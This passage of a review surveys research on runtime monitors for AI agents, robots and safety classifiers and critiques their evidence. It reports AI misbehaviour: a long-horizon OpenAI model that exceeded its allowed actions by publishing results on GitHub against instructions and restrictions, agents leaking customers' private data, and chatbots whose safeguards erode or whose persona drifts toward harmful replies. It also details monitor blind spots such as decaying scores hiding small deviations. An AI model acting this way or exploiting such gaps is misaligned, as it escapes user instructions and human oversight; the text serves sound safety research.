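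The failure times are a more basic problem. Software recorded a failure when the robot dropped an object, picked up the wrong one or stopped making progress, and nobody checked these times by hand. If none of those events occurred, the software recorded the failure when the attempt ran out of time, which could be long after recovery had become impossible. A warning 15 steps before the recorded failure could therefore still come too late for the robot to recover.

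The paper's appendix reports much longer warning times, but these are no better as evidence. In one test with covered images, the warnings came an average of 182 steps before the recorded failure, although the researchers had fitted the classifier to recognise only the last 20. The classifier also raised about ten warnings per attempt, and some early ones may have been false alarms in attempts that later failed for other reasons. During each warning, a dummy action also replaced the robot's normal action, which could have affected the outcome.

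When the researchers changed the colours of the image, the model did not fail once in 100 attempts, although it had failed 43 times with unaltered images. The paper does not explain this. Either the colour change greatly improved the model's performance, or something went wrong in running or recording the attempts.

To measure usable warning time, researchers would need to estimate when recovery becomes impossible. In a simulator, they could return to successive points before each failure and let a reliable controller take over. The latest point from which that controller still completed the task would approximate its last recoverable state. An alarm would be timely only if it came before that point by more than the time needed to hand over control. Mahato and Ren did not test a replacement controller, and they present their classifier as a candidate signal that still needs testing on independent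 attempts.

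## Language-model agents and long conversations

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as opening files or sending emails. It changes its next input by writing part of it, much as a robot changes its next camera image by moving. At each step the model receives a context, which usually contains the user's instructions, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and adds both the action and its result to the context for the next step. In a conversation, the context also includes the user's replies, which depend on what the model wrote before.

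If a user writes a 100-word instruction and each step adds 200 words of output and tool results, the instruction makes up about 1% of the context after 50 steps. A monitor that compares each step with the previous five has a baseline of 1,000 words, all of which the agent wrote or requested.

With such a baseline, a large departure from the task can look like ordinary work. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct one configuration file, and the agent works with ten files at a time, replacing one at every step. Each step shares nine files with the previous step, but after ten steps the agent may be working with none of the original files. Comparing each step with the user's instruction would reveal this, although the monitor would need some way to decide which extra files the task required.

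### Drift and harmful combinations of steps

Strictly speaking, an agent's inputs drift when the distribution of its contexts changes over time. An operator could measure this by comparing contexts from recent runs with those from runs checked earlier, or contexts late in a run with those that are normal for that stage.

An agent's steps can combine to cause harm without any drift in its inputs. Suppose an agent is asked to share a summary of customer feedback with a team. It searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds and sends the team a message that includes the customers' private details. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they leak data. If the agent did this every Monday, its contexts would look similar from week to week, and a drift detector would find no change. An anchored baseline would not help if the reference runs contained the same leak.

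Drift can also be harmless, for example when an agent that keeps notes between sessions gradually makes them shorter. Recent papers on agents use "drift" for both kinds of failure, and for some others.

### Predicting a violation from the steps so far

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) open *SAFETYDRIFT* with the example of the customer data leak, and try to predict such violations before they happen. Their monitor records the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" or "violated". For example, if an agent has read sensitive data, its level is at least "mild". If it has also used the network and its latest action cannot be undone, its level is "violated".

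The researchers treat the levels as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of one-step probabilities, the probability of going from level i to a violation within h steps is

(P^h)_{i, violated}

For instance, an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays at that level. Its chance of a violation within five steps is therefore 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%.

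Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from runs by Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, in a simulated environment. They collected 357 runs on 40 tasks, with an average of 8.3 steps per run. The results varied greatly with the type of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
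| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any level |

The monitor uses a separate table of probabilities for each type of task. In a test on 72 runs, it detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38% of the safe runs. Showing the model the three most recent actions raised these figures to 58% and 47%, so a little more context did not solve the problem.

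However, the type of task alone could explain the monitor's score. By the published counts, a rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task before the agent's first step, and nothing else, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise 20 false alarms in the 171 safe runs. In a test set divided in the same proportions, it would catch 36 of 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs, which matches the monitor's result. A more complex version of the monitor, which also used the previous risk level, got the same score. Following the agent's steps may help an operator decide when to intervene, but the experiment does not show that it improves detection.

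The labels are also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their software checks which tools an agent used but not what an email contained, so it may have counted a violation when the agent had correctly removed the private details. This could have inflated the 100% violation rate in communication tasks, many of which require the agent to send something. They also calculate that every agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from assuming that risk never falls and tasks never end.

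Warning time matters less here than for a robot, because the monitor checks each action before the software carries it out, and an unsent email can usually wait. If the monitor can block the action, even an alarm at the last step meets the timing condition. Earlier warning is still useful because it gives a person time to review the run or suggest a safer way to finish.

None of this shows drift in the strict sense, because the Markov chain uses the same probabilities at every step, so the agent's behavior does not change gradually. The agent does bring the sensitive data into its own context, but the danger comes from what it does with the data next.

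### Comparing each run with the authorised task

A monitor can instead use the user's original request as its baseline. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built one that works as follows:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the request into a short list of things the agent must complete.
2. After each step, a language model describes the step in fixed categories, such as whether it serves the goal and what evidence supports it.
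3. Fixed formulas convert these descriptions into three deviations between 0 and 1, for the agent's role, its goal and its evidence.
4. The monitor combines the deviations into a single score u_t, and adds it to a running total that slowly fades: s_t = 0.85s_{t−1} + u_t.

The running total resembles the CUSUM in the worked example, except that it loses 15% of its value each step. With the published settings, one alarm rule applies when the total exceeds 0.65. A constant deviation of 0.2 would trigger that rule at the fifth step, a deviation of 0.1 would take 23 steps, and one below about 0.0975 would never trigger it. The fading can therefore hide a small constant departure from the task, but not one that keeps growing, because the monitor always measures deviation from the original request.

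He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs based on 80 tasks in desktop software, financial documents and patient records. They report drift F1, which combines the share of drifting runs the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Drift F1 was above 93% in all three settings when either of the two larger language models, GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B, described the steps. At least 95.8% of normal runs in each setting produced no alarm.

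To produce drift in these runs, the researchers first recorded a normal run by Claude Opus 4.6. They then made a second run with the same beginning, but at a chosen step they gave the agent an instruction that sent it off course, for example by widening its role or replacing its goal. The experiment therefore tests whether the monitor notices an abrupt change imposed from outside, rather than gradual drift that the agent causes itself. The score counts an alarm at any step as a detection, so it doesn't measure how long detection took.

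In a harder set of runs, agents seemed to make progress without completing the task, relied on weak evidence, or continued after finishing. The monitor's F1 on these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. It did best on desktop tasks, where the software usually shows that a task is complete. Tasks that involve reading financial documents or patient records often have no such sign, so careful checking and pointless checking look alike. These runs are closer to the unnoticed expansion of a task that an operator might worry about, but the researchers produced them deliberately too.

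Even so, the experiments support using the request as an anchored baseline. In a separate set of 216 runs, the best of nine measures that scored steps individually had an AUC of 0.73, while scores for role, goal and evidence reached at least 0.97. When the researchers changed only the request and kept the run the same, the monitor's score rose as it should, with an AUC of at least 0.96 in each setting. The monitor was therefore responding to the relation between the run and the request, not just to unusual-looking steps.

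An anchored request needs updating when the user legitimately changes the task, so He et al. restart the monitor with the new request. This is sensible, but each small extension the user approves then moves the baseline, as the repeated resets did in the worked example.

For coding agents, the baseline can be a fixed plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that checks whether an agent skips a stage (such as testing its repair), repeats itself, or stays too long in one stage. Recent context makes a poor baseline. For example, when an agent repeats the same action, each step closely resembles the ones before it, so a monitor looking for unusual steps has little to detect. LivePlan can detect this loop because it has a fixed rule against repetition.

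When LivePlan finds a problem, it gives the agent advice and can block the next action. On a set of difficult Python repair tasks, this raised the success rates of three models by 5 to 15 percentage points. A version without the fixed rules, which consulted an adviser every five steps, raised them by 2 to 13 points. Scheduled advice can also come too late. In one run, the adviser wrongly told the agent at step 10 to keep looking for a bug it had just found, and the agent had already decided to stop when useful advice came at step 15.

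A loop is self-caused because the agent's repeated actions fill its recent context. But Liu and colleagues measured how well agents repaired software, not whether the distribution of contexts changed, so their results only resemble evidence of slow self-induced shift.

### OpenAI's monitoring of action sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring in use. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and paused access after the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not revealed.

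In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Despite restrictions on outside access, the model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A check against the original instruction would have revealed the conflict, even if the submission seemed normal compared with the text the model had collected.

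OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. The last recoverable state was therefore just before the model published its results. The case shows how text from a task can displace the user's instruction, but it is not an example of slow shift, because the two sets of instructions conflicted from the start.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Unlike a check on single actions, this setup can assess what a sequence of permitted actions is leading to, and it lets a person examine that sequence before it continues.

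OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and reviewers judged all the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI does not give a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a warning time, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This evidence from real work is encouraging but too limited to show how the monitor would perform against a slow change.

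The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less often. If it bases these adjustments only on recent runs, behaviour that has gradually become common could count as normal. Testing each new version on the original failures would guard against this.

### Safety classifiers under shift

Monitoring can also cover a whole service instead of a single run. Many services use a safety classifier, a model that scores how likely each prompt is to be harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies whether changes in these scores can reveal changes in the incoming prompts.

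The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of the same size from the start of the stream, and it never updates the reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If all the reference scores are below 0.5 and 40 of the latest 100 are above it, the difference at 0.5 is 0.4. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold that Leong set using streams without a shift.

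The main experiment covered 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, window length and random seed. The types of shift included paraphrased harmful prompts, mixed languages and prompts from public collections of attacks. In 694 of the 800 combinations (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

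In all of the other 106 cases, the monitor raised an alarm at some point, but it did so before the shift began, on the matching stream, or both. The 86.8% therefore mostly reflects false alarms rather than difficulty detecting the change. The change was also large, since each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 replacements, most of them harmful. The monitor was therefore detecting the sudden arrival of a different kind of prompt. Leong notes that the experiment does not measure whether the classifiers became less accurate.

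All 800 shifts were abrupt. In smaller side tests with one classifier, Leong introduced paraphrased prompts gradually. The average delay before an alarm was 94 prompts when the change took 50 prompts, and 210 when it took 200. In the slower case, the alarm typically came just after the change had finished, and one of the ten runs produced no alarm. Even these gradual shifts were much faster than a change over weeks of use.

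None of the shifts was self-induced, because every stream came from a fixed collection of prompts that the classifier's decisions did not affect. On a real service, those decisions might change later prompts, since someone whose harmless question is blocked may reword it or stop asking.

Leong also simulated a steady mixture in which only a small share of prompts had changed. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the mixture in at least 80% of streams. A CUSUM reached the same detection rate with a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts, which agrees with the worked example. The simulation favoured all the detectors because they started when the change began.

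A monitor with an anchored baseline can raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless prompts from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate reached 100% in one run of the experiment and stayed near 6.6% in another, and Leong draws no conclusion from those runs.

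For long deployments in which harmless traffic also drifts, Leong recommends a rolling reference window. That would reduce false alarms but also hide slow shift. Suppose the share of harmful prompts rises steadily from 0% to 100% over 10,000 prompts, and harmful prompts always score higher than harmless ones. With a fixed reference and a threshold of 0.29, close to one that Leong used, a window of 100 prompts would trigger an alarm by about prompt 3,000. With a rolling reference, the share of harmful prompts in two neighbouring windows of 100 would differ by at most about one percentage point on average.

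### Drift within a long conversation

A chatbot's behavior can change during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, whereas chatbots trained on user feedback change through updates to their weights. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI describes a gradual failure in real use but does not say how quickly it develops or how much of it comes from the model's own earlier replies.

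Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a related change in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activity of three openly available models playing many characters, and found a direction in that activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other characters. They then tracked each model's position along this direction during long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and when users asked them to reflect on their own nature. Models that had moved further away were more likely to give harmful replies.

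This is closer to slow self-induced shift than the agent experiments are, because nobody inserted an instruction to change course at a chosen step. The shift is also measured from a fixed baseline, the model's position when it acts as the usual assistant. But the cause is unclear. The latest user message was a strong predictor of the model's position, so the model may mainly be responding to what the user just wrote, and that message is itself partly a response to the model. Another language model played the user in these conversations, and real users might steer them differently.

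Context length may also matter. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. This forgetting could be self-induced, since most of the context in such a run comes from the model and its tools, but it might also happen after any long text, whoever wrote it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the earlier part of a conversation and keeping the latest user message the same. They could replace the model's earlier replies with replies to the same messages from fresh sessions, or replace the whole earlier conversation with unrelated text of equal length. If the model's final reply also got worse after the unrelated text, length would be a likely cause. If it got worse only after the model's own earlier replies, those replies would be the likelier cause. The comparison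 would be imperfect because the user wrote each message in response to the original replies and might have responded differently to the substitutes.
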